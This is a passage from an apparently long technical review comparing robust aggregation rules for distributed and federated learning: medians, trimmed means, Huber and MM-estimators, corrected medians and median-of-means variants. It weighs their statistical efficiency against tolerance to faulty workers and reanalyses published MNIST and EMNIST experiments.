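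Both coefficients can be reduced to 1. In each coordinate, the median differs from the mean by at most the average absolute distance of the updates from the mean. By the triangle inequality, the vector of these averages has length at most the average distance between an update and the mean. The same bound therefore holds for the whole vector, so the factor √d comes from the proof, not from the coordinate-wise median.

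| Analysis | Geometric median | Coordinate-wise median |
|---|---|---|
| Allouah and colleagues | 4 | 4 |
| *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* | 4 | 4 |
| Chen, Zhang and Huang | 1 | just under 1 |
| Bolatov and colleagues, unsquared distances | 2 | 2√d |

Bareilles and colleagues address the ambiguity by defining κ* as a rule's smallest valid coefficient. They show that some earlier bounds described as tight are not. For Krum with 101 workers and f = 0, they prove κ* is between 0.98 and 5.8. For the version of MultiKrum that averages m − f updates, their upper bound is 1 when f = 0, even though the rule then averages every update and so has a true error of zero. A nonzero upper bound at f = 0 is therefore not evidence that a rule loses accuracy in a clean run.

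Even an exact κ* describes only the worst possible arrangement of updates. The squared gap between the median and the mean can be 98% of the variance when 101 workers each hold −1 or +1, but it is only about 1% when each worker averages ten exponentially distributed examples. Measuring the gap on honest updates is more informative, especially late in training, when the true gradient is small and the gap can cancel it.

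## What accuracy gap have experiments without attackers measured?

In published experiments without attackers, the accuracy loss from using a median instead of averaging ranged from nothing measurable to about 18 percentage points. The loss was around one point or less when all workers drew from the same data in batches of 32 images. It was 16 to 18 points when the classes had very unequal sizes and most workers held a single class. In one comparison from 2026, the median was slightly more accurate than averaging in several settings. Most of these experiments trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, and few compared the aggregation rules on equal terms.

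### What does a fair comparison need?

The simplest test trains the same model twice on the same data with every worker honest, once with the mean and once with the median. The accuracies can still differ because of the step size, since the best one depends on the rule. Under Gaussian noise, as in the quadratic example, the median needs a step about a third smaller to reach the same final error as the mean. With skewed updates, the median may instead work better with a larger step, because if most workers send zero for many entries, the median is zero there and the whole vector is shorter than the mean. An experimenter who tunes the step size for averaging and reuses it for the median favours averaging by an unknown amount.

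Accuracy also varies between runs because of random initialisation and random batches. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 points, a plausible value for small digit-recognition networks. With three runs per rule, the mean accuracies must differ by about 0.45 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. With ten runs per rule, 0.19 points is enough.

The task should be hard enough for differences in accuracy to show. If averaging classifies 99% of test images correctly, a rule that makes twice as many errors loses only one percentage point, so the ratio of errors is more informative than the difference in accuracy. The size of the test set also limits how small a difference can be detected. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 99% has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

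Both runs should continue well past the phase in which the loss falls quickly, since the two rules make nearly the same progress during that phase. They should also weight the workers alike. Federated averaging usually gives more weight to workers with more examples, whereas an ordinary median counts every worker equally, so part of a measured gap may come from the difference in weighting. Reporting accuracy for each class also helps, because a rule can ignore a rare class completely with very little loss in overall accuracy.

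### A clean mean against an attacked median

The 2018 experiments of Yin and colleagues do not measure the accuracy lost by using the median without attackers, though they are easily mistaken for doing so. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, evenly among the workers. In two experiments, the Byzantine workers replaced every label y with 9 − y, so that a 0 became a 9, and computed their gradients correctly from the wrong labels. In another, each worker trained its own model, the Byzantine workers used random labels, and the server combined the finished models in a single round. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

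| Experiment | Workers | Byzantine share | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 | 10% | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression | 40 | 5% | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Logistic regression, one round | 10 | 10% | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | – |

The convolutional network's accuracy was 6.9 points higher with the mean and no attacker than with the median under attack. That difference combines three effects: the model lost a tenth of its correctly labelled data, the Byzantine worker still had some influence on the median, and the median would have been less precise than the mean even with ten honest workers.

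If nine workers send Gaussian updates and the Byzantine worker always sends an extreme value on the same side, the median shifts by about 0.14 standard deviations of a single update on average. This shift is less than half the median's random error of 0.37 standard deviations, but it has the same direction in every round, so it does not average out.

Two further runs would have separated the effects. The mean of the nine honest workers would have shown how much accuracy was lost to the missing data, and the median of ten honest workers would have shown how much was lost by using the median instead of the mean. Yin and colleagues needed neither run because they were testing whether the median withstands an attack.

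The trimmed mean lost the same data to the same attack but finished 3.3 points above the median. This suggests that some of the 6.9-point gap comes from the choice of rule, although the two rules may also respond differently to the attack. With logistic regression and 40 workers, the median did slightly better than the trimmed mean and finished 0.8 points below the clean mean. That experiment had a simpler model, more workers and a smaller share of Byzantine workers, so it is impossible to tell which of these reduced the gap. The tables also give a single accuracy for each setting and don't report how much it varied between runs.

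### Clean runs with unequal classes

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the rules with no Byzantine workers. They trained a small convolutional network on a version of MNIST in which each class has about half as many examples as the one before, so the largest class is about 500 times the size of the smallest. To make the workers' data heterogeneous, they sorted the images by label and divided the sorted list equally among the workers. As a result, about half the workers had only the largest class, about a quarter had only the second largest, and the rest shared the other eight classes.

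The number of workers is given as 20 in the main text and 24 in the appendix. Each worker computed its gradient on 32 images per round for 4,500 rounds, without momentum. Every rule used a step size of 0.01. The accuracies below are averages over the last 150 rounds of three runs with different seeds. For the last column, the server used bucketing, which averages the updates in random pairs before applying the rule to those averages.

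| Rule | Same data | Heterogeneous data | Heterogeneous data, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 ± 0.10 | 98.75 ± 0.02 | 98.74 ± 0.02 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 ± 0.22 | 80.36 ± 0.05 | 95.59 ± 0.89 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 ± 0.08 | 82.60 ± 0.84 | 97.34 ± 0.58 |
| Krum | 97.95 ± 0.25 | 89.90 ± 4.75 | 93.27 ± 0.10 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 ± 0.10 | 98.78 ± 0.06 | 98.75 ± 0.02 |

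When all workers drew from the same data, the mean misclassified 1.21% of the test images, the geometric median 1.38%, Krum 2.05% and the coordinate-wise median 2.28%. Karimireddy and colleagues describe the medians and Krum as matching averaging in this setting. The accuracies are close, but the coordinate-wise median made nearly twice as many errors as the mean. If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, the losses of Krum and the coordinate-wise median are too large to be due to chance. The geometric median's loss of 0.17 points is not clearly different from zero, which fits the theory that it is nearly as precise as the mean in high dimensions.

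With heterogeneous data, averaging lost almost no accuracy, while the coordinate-wise median scored 18 points lower than averaging, the geometric median 16 and Krum 9. Krum's accuracy varied too much between runs for three runs to show whether it is better than the geometric median. Centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can move the aggregate, was as accurate as averaging.

These losses are worse than they look, because the test set is as imbalanced as the training set. The two largest classes make up 75% of the test images and the three largest 88%. A model with 80% or 83% accuracy may therefore recognise only two or three of the ten digits, which is also how Karimireddy and colleagues interpret the results. On a test set with classes of equal size, a model that recognised three digits perfectly and no others would score about 30%.

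The same problem could affect the results for identical data. The four smallest classes together make up only 1.5% of an imbalanced test set, so an aggregation rule could produce a model that never recognizes them and lose about as much accuracy as the coordinate-wise median did. The appendix lists both a balanced and an imbalanced version of the data for this experiment but does not make clear which one the identical-data runs used. If they used the imbalanced version, the loss of about one point might come from a failure to recognize several digits.

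The server approximated the geometric median with only eight iterations, so the exact geometric median might lose slightly more accuracy than the table shows.

Bucketing recovered about 15 of the 18 accuracy points that the coordinate-wise median lost on heterogeneous data. With bucketing, the coordinate-wise median was still three points less accurate than averaging, the geometric median 1.4 points less accurate and Krum 5.5 points less accurate.

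### One image per worker

With very small batches, median aggregation can fail badly even if all workers draw from the same data. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* reports an experiment with 16 workers and no attackers on an imbalanced version of MNIST. The images were shuffled before being divided among the workers, so no worker's data differed systematically from another's. Each worker sent the gradient of a single image per round.

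The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum all stopped at about 75% accuracy. This is the combined share of the two largest classes, and the network did not learn the other eight digits. The network would have scored at most 20% on a test set with equally sized classes. The experiments had as few as two repetitions, but three different rules are unlikely to have all stopped at this share by chance.

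The trimmed mean and centred clipping were not limited in this way. The trimmed mean's result may be weak evidence about robust aggregation, though, because the paper ties the number of discarded values to the number of Byzantine workers. With no attackers, the trimmed mean may have been the ordinary mean.

Karimireddy and colleagues write that larger batches easily overcome this failure when workers have identical data, and their results with 32 images per worker support this. However, 32 images may be too few for the rarest classes. If a class makes up 1.6% of the data, as the sixth largest does here, about 60% of batches of 32 images contain no example of it. For the smallest class, with about one image in a thousand, 97% of batches contain none. Larger batches would reduce this problem, but an overall accuracy of 98% would not show whether they had eliminated it.

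### Federated tasks with real users

Sorting images by label makes workers' data differ far more than most users' data does. Pillutla and colleagues tested the geometric median on data that already came from different people. In one task, the model recognised handwritten letters and digits from the EMNIST dataset. Each of 1,000 writers was a worker, with a median of 160 training images per writer. In the other, the model predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays, and each of 628 roles was a worker. Each role had between 90 and 70,600 training examples.

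In each round, the server selected a tenth of the writers or a twentieth of the roles and combined their models using either a weighted average or a geometric median with the same weights. Pillutla and colleagues ran each experiment five times. They tuned the step size for averaging on uncorrupted data and reused it for the geometric median, which if anything favours averaging.

With no corrupted workers, the plots show equal progress per round for the geometric median and averaging. But the server had to compute three averages to approximate each geometric median, so the geometric median needed about three times the communication. The Shakespeare model reached about the same highest accuracy with both methods. The convolutional network on EMNIST reached a higher accuracy with averaging, but the geometric median runs used up their communication budget before they converged, so the gap may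 reflect the extra communication rather than a worse final model. The results appear only as curves, so a difference of a few tenths of a point could easily be missed.

A small gap is to be expected in these experiments. Each EMNIST round combined 100 models with many parameters, and the geometric median is close to the mean when workers' differences are spread over many directions. Each writer also contributed many different characters, so no group of workers had a class that the others lacked. As in the digit experiments, stopping the median calculation after a few steps may have kept the aggregate closer to the mean.

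The Shakespeare experiment trained a language model without attackers, but the model was tiny by current standards. It was a recurrent network with 128 hidden units that predicted the next character, out of 53 possible ones, from the previous 20. Few characters are so rare that most workers never encounter them, but many of the words or word fragments in a large model's vocabulary are. The tie between the rules is therefore weak evidence about large language models, and it concerns only the geometric median.

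### A comparison from 2026

More recently, Makris, Dousis and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Federated Learning Aggregation Strategies*, compared seven federated methods without attackers, including the weighted average and the coordinate-wise median. They trained small convolutional networks with the Adam optimiser at its default settings, and every worker took part in every round. In the heterogeneous version, a random split gave each worker a different mixture of classes, which is much milder than giving most workers only one class. The table shows their MNIST results.

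| Workers and rounds | Data | Average | Median | Median minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 workers, 25 rounds | Same | 95.38 | 95.81 | +0.43 |
| 10 workers, 25 rounds | Heterogeneous | 95.17 | 93.00 | −2.17 |
| 20 workers, 50 rounds | Same | 94.93 | 95.24 | +0.31 |
| 20 workers, 50 rounds | Heterogeneous | 93.18 | 94.79 | +1.61 |

The median was more accurate than averaging in three of the four settings. With ten workers on heterogeneous data, it was two points worse than averaging, but with twenty it was more than one and a half points better. No theory of the median's bias predicts that changing only the number of workers would cause this reversal, so other causes are more likely.

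Chance is one possible explanation. The results for ten workers are averages of three runs, but the tables don't show how much the runs varied. In the first row, the median had higher accuracy but also higher loss (0.202 compared with 0.176), which might happen if the two models were about equally good. Weighting is another possible explanation. The average gave more weight to workers with more examples, whereas the median counted all workers equally, and the random split may have given workers very different amounts of data.

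Training was also short. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST, whereas the network of Karimireddy and colleagues reached nearly 99% under averaging. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs, the median reached 39% with identical data and 27% with heterogeneous data. Small convolutional networks score far higher with full training, so the experiment mostly measured early progress, when the choice between the mean and the median usually matters least.

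On CIFAR-10, FedProx, which averages updates but penalises workers for moving far from the shared model, scored about four points higher than the median with identical data and more than five points higher with heterogeneous data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the median was the most accurate of the seven methods, scoring 81% with identical data and 79% with heterogeneous data. Makris and colleagues attribute this to its resistance to extreme or skewed updates. That is plausible, but the MNIST results for ten workers do not support it, because moving from identical to heterogeneous data lowered accuracy by 2.8 points with the median and only 0.2 with averaging.

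The other methods in the study show how much the server's step affects accuracy. Two of them, FedAvgM and FedAdam, also average the updates, but FedAvgM then adds momentum and FedAdam adjusts the step for each parameter. With ten workers and heterogeneous MNIST data, FedAvgM scored 76.7% and FedAdam 96.2%. This difference of almost 20 points is about nine times the gap between the ordinary average and the median in the same setting. Without separate tuning, a two-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the aggregation rule.

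On MNIST with ten workers, the median took about twice as long to calculate as the average, but still less than 1% of the time the workers spent on training.

### Why can a rule ignore most updates and lose so little?

Less efficient rules did not always lose more accuracy. In the experiment with identical data, Krum used one update out of 20 or 24 in each round, so its variance was probably about twenty times the mean's, and it lost 0.84 points of accuracy. The coordinate-wise median lost more, 1.07 points, although its efficiency for 20 Gaussian updates is about 0.68, so its variance should be about one and a half times the mean's.

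Krum's small loss of accuracy is less surprising when its run is compared to ordinary training with smaller batches. With 20 workers, averaging uses 640 images for each step, while Krum uses only the 32 from the worker it selects. A gradient from 32 images is noisy but usually points in a useful direction, and many networks train well on batches of that size. Later steps also correct much of the noise in earlier ones.

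The remaining effect can be small, as the quadratic example shows. For small steps, noise adds about γv/4 to the final loss, where γ is the step size and v is the variance of the aggregate summed over all coordinates. Suppose a single update has a total variance of 1 and the step size is 0.01. Noise then adds 0.0025 to the loss with one update and 0.000125 with the average of 20. The first figure is twenty times the second, but both could be negligible next to the loss that remains for other reasons, such as ambiguous images or a limited model.

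Accuracy is even less sensitive to noise than loss is. A test image counts as correct if the right digit receives the highest score, whatever the margin. If noise lowers the network's probability for the right digit from 0.99 to 0.90, the loss on that image rises about tenfold but the accuracy does not change. Only images close to the boundary between two digits can change from correct to incorrect, and few MNIST images are that close for a well-trained network.

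The coordinate-wise median did no better than Krum, although it should have been almost as accurate as averaging if noise were the only cause. Bias from skewed gradients is a likelier explanation, and the results with bucketing offer some support for it. Bucketing, which here averages the updates in pairs, changes the variance of the median by only about 6% under Gaussian noise, because each value is more precise but there are half as many. However, it halves the bias from skewness, because each value averages 64 images instead of 32. With identical data, bucketing reduced the median's gap from 1.07 points to 0.54. With three runs per setting, this improvement is only just larger than chance would explain, so it only suggests that bias is the cause.

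A step size that was too small for the median could produce a similar pattern. If skewness made the median shorter than the mean, training would have been slower, and bucketing would have sped it up by bringing the median closer to the mean. A run with a larger step size could test this, since the gap would disappear if the median's direction was adequate and its length was merely too short.

In the heterogeneous runs, by contrast, accuracy fell more than relative efficiency could have predicted. The geometric median lost almost no accuracy when workers had identical data, as expected from its high efficiency, but it lost 16 points when they held different classes.

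An experiment can measure efficiency and bias more directly by varying the number of workers under averaging. If the median of 20 workers ends with the same loss as the mean of 13, with the step size tuned for each, the median's efficiency in that task is about 0.65, regardless of test accuracy. If the median of 20 workers ends with a higher loss than the mean of one or two, the cause is probably bias rather than noise. Repeating the comparison with 100 workers would make the distinction clearer, since only the gap from noise should shrink.

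## Which aggregation rules recover the lost precision and keep the protection?

Several aggregation rules recover most of the precision that the median loses under Gaussian noise and still withstand bad workers. They use more than the middle value, which raises their efficiency to between about 0.84 and 0.99, compared with 0.64 for the median. Some tolerate fewer bad workers than the median does. Others still tolerate almost half, but they need a reliable estimate of how much honest workers' updates vary. None of them removes the bias that arises when workers hold different data.

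### Trimmed means

If a trimmed mean discards a share α of the values at each end, its variance multiplied by m, for Gaussian noise with σ² = 1 and many workers, is

2·(G + αz²) / (1 − 2α)²

as in *The asymptotic variance of trimmed mean of a normal(0,1) distribution*. Here z is the point that a share α of the values exceeds, and G is the integral of t² times the Gaussian density from 0 to z. The numerator is the variance that the values would have if the server moved every discarded value to z or −z instead of dropping it.

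| Trimmed at each end | Efficiency | Workers needed to match a mean of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.974 | 103 |
| 10% | 0.943 | 106 |
| 20% | 0.874 | 114 |
| 25% | 0.837 | 120 |
| 40% | 0.720 | 139 |
| Limit of 50% (median) | 0.637 | 157 |

With 10% trimming, the server discards a fifth of the values, but the variance rises by only 6%. *3.7 Robust estimators* gives the same figure. The loss is small because the discarded values still determine which values remain. As α approaches one half, only the median is left and the efficiency falls to 2/π. *New Techniques for High-Contrast Imaging with ADI* (2012), a paper on combining telescope images, derives the efficiency for a finite number of values and reaches the same limit.

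Systems with few workers allow few levels of trimming. With three or four workers, trimming one value from each end gives the median, so the trimmed mean has no advantage. With five workers, trimming one value from each end leaves three values, and their average has an efficiency of 0.88, compared with 0.70 for the median. However, this trimmed mean withstands one bad worker instead of the median's two.

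The trimmed mean also has a guaranteed minimum efficiency when the noise is not Gaussian. Moving extreme values inwards cannot increase the variance, so by the formula above the efficiency is at least (1 − 2α)². This lower bound is 0.81 for 5% trimming and 0.64 for 10%, but it falls to zero as the rule approaches the median. Bickel and Lehmann's *Descriptive Statistics for Nonparametric Models II. Location* compares three broad classes of estimators. Only trimmed means and certain other weighted quantiles were both robust and guaranteed to be highly efficient relative to the mean under every distribution.

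A trimmed mean tolerates a share of bad workers equal to the share of values it trims. Protecting against heavy-tailed noise from honest workers requires less trimming. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) shows that if the variance is finite, then under mild further conditions the trimmed mean has the best possible constant in its error bounds while trimming a vanishing share of the values. A server with thousands of workers could therefore trim a handful of updates and lose almost no precision, but it would then withstand only a handful of bad workers.

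### One loss function for the mean and the median

The trimmed mean gives each value a weight of either one or zero, whereas M-estimation makes the weight depend on the value's distance y from the aggregate. The mean and the median each minimise the total of a particular loss function, and M-estimation allows any loss function ρ(y). Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives a weighted average in which each value has weight ρ′(y)/y.

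| Rule | Loss ρ(y) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | y²/2 | 1 |
| Median | y | 1/y |
| Huber | y²/2 up to c, then cy − c²/2 | 1 up to c, then c/y |
| Tukey | rises smoothly up to c, then constant | (1 − y²/c²)² up to c, then 0 |

Huber's rule treats values within a distance c of its estimate as the mean does, and values farther away as the median does. It approaches the mean as c grows and the median as c shrinks to zero. With c measured in standard deviations of a single update, the efficiency under Gaussian noise is 0.79 at c = 0.5, 0.90 at c = 1, 0.95 at c = 1.345 and 0.99 at c = 2.

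To use such a constant, the server must know the standard deviation, but a single bad worker can make the ordinary estimate of it arbitrarily large. A common substitute is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The server computes the median of the values, then the median of their distances from it. Multiplying the result by 1.48 makes it match the standard deviation under Gaussian noise.

For the seven values 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 11, the median is 4 and the median distance from it (the MAD) is 2, which gives an estimated standard deviation of 2.97. Huber's rule with c = 1.345 returns 4.66, between the median and the mean of 5. If the worker that sent 11 had sent a million instead, the median and the MAD would not change, and Huber's rule would still return 4.66.

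With a robust scale such as this, Huber's rule tolerates almost half the workers being bad, whatever c is, but bad workers can shift it further than they can shift the median. Martin and Zamar (1993), in *Efficiency-Constrained Bias-Robust Estimation of Location*, cite Peter Huber's 1964 proof that the median has the smallest worst-case bias when a given share of otherwise Gaussian data is contaminated. The
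 proof covers all rules whose result shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally. Martin and Zamar add that the median's efficiency of 2/π may be unacceptably low, so they look for the smallest bias among rules that have a required efficiency.

The difference in bias is moderate. If a tenth of many workers send extreme values on the same side, the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations of a single update, the 25% trimmed mean by 0.15 and Huber's rule with c = 1.345 by about 0.20. In *Maxbias Curves of Robust Location Estimators based on Subranges*, Croux and Haesbroeck plotted the worst-case bias of several rules against the level of contamination. Among the rules based on parts of the sorted data, they favoured the 25% trimmed mean, whose worst-case bias is close to the median's for up to 25% contamination. Over that range, Huber's rule had a larger bias than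 the trimmed mean when tuned for 95% efficiency, but a slightly smaller one when tuned for the trimmed mean's 84%.

### A median start and an efficient finish

Tukey's loss is constant beyond c, so a distant value has no influence. But the total loss can have several local minima. If 40% of the workers send values in a tight cluster far from the rest, the loss may have one minimum near the honest values and another near the cluster, and the starting point determines which one the server finds.

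MM-estimation gets its tolerance to adversaries from a robust starting point and its efficiency from reweighting. The server first computes a robust but inefficient centre and a robust scale, for example the median and the MAD. It then computes Tukey's weights around that centre, takes the weighted average as the new centre, and repeats with the scale held fixed. With the usual setting of c = 4.685 standard deviations, the efficiency under Gaussian noise is 0.95.

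For the seven values, this procedure starts at the median, 4, and ends at 4.73. If the 11 becomes a million, that value gets zero weight and the result is 3.93, close to the average of the other six. Bad workers do more damage to such a rule by sending moderately distant values than extreme ones, because the server does not detect the moderate ones as outliers.

The scale estimate can also fail when there are no bad workers. If more than half the workers send zero for an entry, as can happen for the embedding of a rare word, both the median and the MAD are zero. Every nonzero update is then infinitely many MADs from the median, so the server must either keep the median or use a separate rule for such entries.

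### REF-Diffusion

Vlaski and colleagues built MM-estimation into a decentralised learning algorithm called REF-Diffusion, for "robust and efficient". Each agent takes a gradient step on its own data, collects its neighbours' updated models, and combines them entry by entry with weights from an MM-estimator.

The convergence theorem assumes strongly convex losses, an honest majority in every neighbourhood, and weights close to 1 for honest agents and close to 0 for malicious ones. Under these assumptions, the algorithm approximately averages over the honest agents, so known results for averaging imply a final squared error of the order of the step size. The theorem therefore assumes the rule's efficiency instead of proving it. An error bound of this order also would not reveal a constant factor such as π/2.

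The assumption is only roughly true even in a clean run. At c = 4.685, an honest update one standard deviation from the centre gets a weight of 0.91, one at two gets 0.67, and one at three gets 0.35. The efficiency loss is still only about 5%, because few Gaussian updates are that far out and the weights fall off equally on both sides.

In the experiment, 32 agents, all able to communicate with one another, learned a linear regression with ten parameters. In each iteration, every agent received one new example, with independent standard Gaussian inputs and a noise variance of 0.01. Malicious agents added a constant to every entry of their updates. Vlaski and colleagues compared averaging, the coordinate-wise median, and REF-Diffusion, which used Tukey's loss and started from the median and the MAD. They varied the size of the constant while keeping one malicious agent, and varied the share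 of malicious agents while keeping the constant at 1,000.

The REF-Diffusion paper concludes that its algorithm performs on par with averaging when no agent misbehaves. However, the comparison without misbehaving agents appears only at the edge of plots whose scale runs from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁷, and no table gives the final errors. A 57% higher variance would be very hard to see on such a scale because it is only a fifth of one power of ten.

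The gradient noise in this experiment is also far from Gaussian. Once the model is close to the optimum, each entry of an honest gradient is nearly the product of two independent Gaussian values, an input and a noise term. That distribution has a sharp peak at zero, which makes the median of 32 such values more precise than their mean. But the median also responds more weakly to the true gradient, so the model trains more slowly. The experiment shows that the rule resists large corruptions, but it cannot confirm that the rule recovers the 36% of efficiency lost under Gaussian noise. The established theory of MM-estimators is better evidence that it does.

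### Combining many quantiles

Averaging quantiles on either side of the median can also recover precision. In a symmetric distribution, the 25th and 75th percentiles are equally far from the centre, so their average estimates the centre. Under Gaussian noise this average has an efficiency of 0.81, but it can tolerate bad values from at most a quarter of the workers. Adding percentiles further out raises the efficiency but lowers the fraction of bad workers the rule can tolerate.

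*Variance Reduced Median-of-Means Estimator for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Inference* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to use outer quantiles and still tolerate almost half the workers being bad. The server takes the median M of the workers' averages, counts how many averages lie below certain fixed levels, and uses these counts to correct M without computing the other quantiles.

Let s be the estimated standard deviation of one worker's average, and choose K shares τ_k = k/(K + 1). For each share, let Δ_k be the point below which that share of standard Gaussian values lies, and let C_k be the number of averages at or below M + s·Δ_k. The corrected estimate is

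M + s/(m·D) · Σ (m·τ_k − C_k)

where D is the sum of the standard Gaussian density at the K points. If M happens to be too low, the levels are too low as well, so fewer averages than expected lie below them and the correction is positive. A worker that sends a million counts as one value above every level, just like an honest worker slightly above the highest level. With K = 10, the whole correction can never exceed 1.63·s.

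The efficiency for Gaussian averages depends only on K. It is 2/π ≈ 0.64 with K = 1, where there is no correction, and rises to 0.86 with K = 3, 0.91 with K = 5 and 0.94 with K = 10, approaching 3/π ≈ 0.955 as K grows. The computing time is of the same order as for the median.

Tu and colleagues tested the rule with K = 10 on Gaussian data split among 101 machines with 1,000 examples each, and repeated the test 500 times. The table shows the average error in estimating a mean with 30 coordinates.

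| Bad machines | Median | Corrected median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0211 | 0.0175 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.0223 | 0.0192 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.0234 | 0.0209 | 0.89 |
| 15% | 0.0249 | 0.0227 | 0.91 |

The clean ratio of 0.83 is close to the 0.82 that the efficiencies predict. In theory, averaging all the data would give an error of about 0.017, so the correction recovers most of the lost precision. Raising K from 10 to 100 made almost no difference. The advantage shrank as bad machines were added, but this attack was mild. The false values were random and centred on zero, so they did not push the estimate steadily in one direction.

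The main weakness is the scale s. Tu and colleagues estimate it from examples held by the server, which they assume are never corrupted, but in federated learning the server often has no data. If the workers' data differ, s measures only the noise within one machine's data and is too small. If s is far too small, the correction vanishes and the result is the plain median. If s is far too large and there are many quantiles, the correction overshoots the mean, moving the result about 1.4 times the distance from the median to the mean. The theory for the limiting efficiency also requires identically distributed data and far fewer workers than examples per worker.

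### Averaging overlapping groups

A server can also recover the lost efficiency without a scale estimate by taking the median of averages over overlapping groups of workers. For groups of two, it averages every pair of updates and takes the median of those averages. This is the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, and its efficiency under Gaussian noise is 3/π. *Robust and efficient mean estimation* points out that Minsker's modified median of means, which takes the median of the averages over all possible groups of a given size, is a higher-order version of the same estimator and needs no tuning to the noise level.

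The original modification works on single examples, which a server in distributed learning does not receive. Minsker (2023), in *Efficient median of means estimator*, showed that small blocks of examples work as well. The estimator divides the data into blocks, averages every possible group of l blocks, and takes the median of those averages. Its limiting variance is σ², the same as the mean's, if l grows slowly with the amount of data and the examples have slightly more than two finite moments. If each block is one worker's data, the server can compute the estimator from ordinary updates.

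For a fixed group size l and many Gaussian updates, the efficiency is 1/(l·arcsin(1/l)). But a single bad worker spoils every group it belongs to. If a share α of the workers is bad, about (1 − α)^l of the groups are clean, and the median protects against the bad workers only if more than half of the groups are clean.

| Group size | Efficiency | Tolerance | Groups among 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
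| 1 | 0.637 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 29% | 4,950 |
| 3 | 0.981 | 21% | 161,700 |
| 4 | 0.989 | 16% | 3,921,225 |

An efficiency of exactly 1 requires groups so large that the tolerated share of bad workers falls to zero. The groups must also overlap to improve efficiency, since the median of disjoint group averages, as in bucketing, has an efficiency of about 2/π, like the plain median.

Minsker calls the exact computation "prohibitively expensive" and suggests drawing groups at random instead. The limiting distribution stays the same if the number of random groups is much larger than m/l. With 100 workers and groups of four, a thousand random groups would raise the variance by only about 4%. However, Minsker did not know whether the sharp bounds on large errors also hold for random groups.

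Another approach is to make the objective robust instead of the gradient, by minimising a robust estimate of the average loss. In a later paper, Minsker shows that for a wide class of parametric problems, the resulting model often has the same limiting variance as one trained on the average loss itself.

### Truncated losses for whole updates

The rules so far treat each entry of an update separately. A server can instead judge the whole update by its distance from the centre, as the geometric median and centred clipping do. Centred clipping was as accurate as averaging in the clean runs of Karimireddy and colleagues. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that centred clipping is equivalent to Huber's rule applied to these distances. Both equal the mean if the clipping radius is longer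 than every distance.

Under Huber's loss, even a very distant update pulls the centre with a fixed force. Wang and colleagues show that outliers can therefore move the result away from the honest average even if the calculation starts at that average. They propose the truncated-quadratic loss, which is y²/2 up to a threshold τ and constant beyond it. In each iteration, the server adds up the differences between the centre and each update within τ of it, divides by the total number of workers, and moves the centre by the result.

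When the noise has similar strength in many directions, honest updates are all about equally far from their average. A threshold τ slightly larger than that distance includes all of them and gives an efficiency close to 1, but if τ is slightly smaller, it excludes them all and the centre stops moving. Setting τ is therefore more delicate than setting the constant in Huber's rule.

Wang and colleagues set τ² to (1 − δ)/δ times the sum of two terms, where δ is the assumed share of bad workers. The first term is the squared distance between the current centre and the honest average, and the second is the average squared distance of honest updates from that average. Both terms are unknown, so the server estimates them from coordinate-wise medians and median absolute deviations. As δ approaches zero, τ grows without bound and the rule approaches the mean.

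Their formula for the MAD omits the usual factor of 1.48, so under Gaussian noise it gives only about 45% of the true variance. In many dimensions, τ would then be smaller than the distance from the honest average to a typical honest update once δ exceeds about 31%. This matters because Wang and colleagues suggest assuming the largest possible number of bad workers when the true number is unknown. They prove that the rule remains robust in that case, but their error bound grows with the assumed number.

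Their experiments on MNIST with 20 workers, half of whose data was sorted by label, show why truncation might be worth this trouble. With five attackers flipping bits in their updates, accuracy was 95.8% with the truncated loss, 93.6% with the coordinate-wise median and 9.8% with Huber's rule, no better than guessing. When the five attackers sent Gaussian noise instead, the three rules reached 96.2%, 94.9% and 96.7%. The MNIST tables include no runs without attackers, so they do not show how much the truncated loss lowers accuracy in that case.

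### Efficiency against tolerance

The efficiencies below are for Gaussian noise, many workers and identically distributed data. The tolerance is the largest share of bad workers that cannot move the result arbitrarily far.

| Rule | Clean efficiency | Tolerance | What it costs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | None | All protection |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.64 | Almost 50% | 57% more workers for the same precision |
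| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 0.94 | 10% | A limit on bad workers, set in advance |
| Trimmed mean, 25% at each end | 0.84 | 25% | The same, with less precision |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 0.95 | Almost 50% | A tuning constant, a robust scale and more bias under attack |
| MM-estimation with Tukey's loss | 0.95 | Almost 50% | A tuning constant, a robust scale and repeated reweighting |
| Corrected median, K = 10 | 0.94 | Almost 50% | Clean data on the server and similar data on all workers |
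| Median of pair averages | 0.95 | 29% | About m²/2 averages for every coordinate |
| Median of averages of four | 0.99 | 16% | Millions of averages, or random groups |
| Truncated-quadratic loss, many similar directions | Close to 1 | Almost 50% | An assumed number of bad workers and an accurate threshold |

Light trimming recovers most of the precision lost by using the median. To match the precision of a mean of 100 workers, the median needs 157, the 10% trimmed mean 106 and the median of averages of four 101. Light trimming therefore suits an operator who expects few bad workers, and it needs neither a scale estimate nor extra computation. More elaborate rules are worth considering mainly when more than about a tenth of the workers might fail at once.

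## Which methods remove the bias, and what do they cost?

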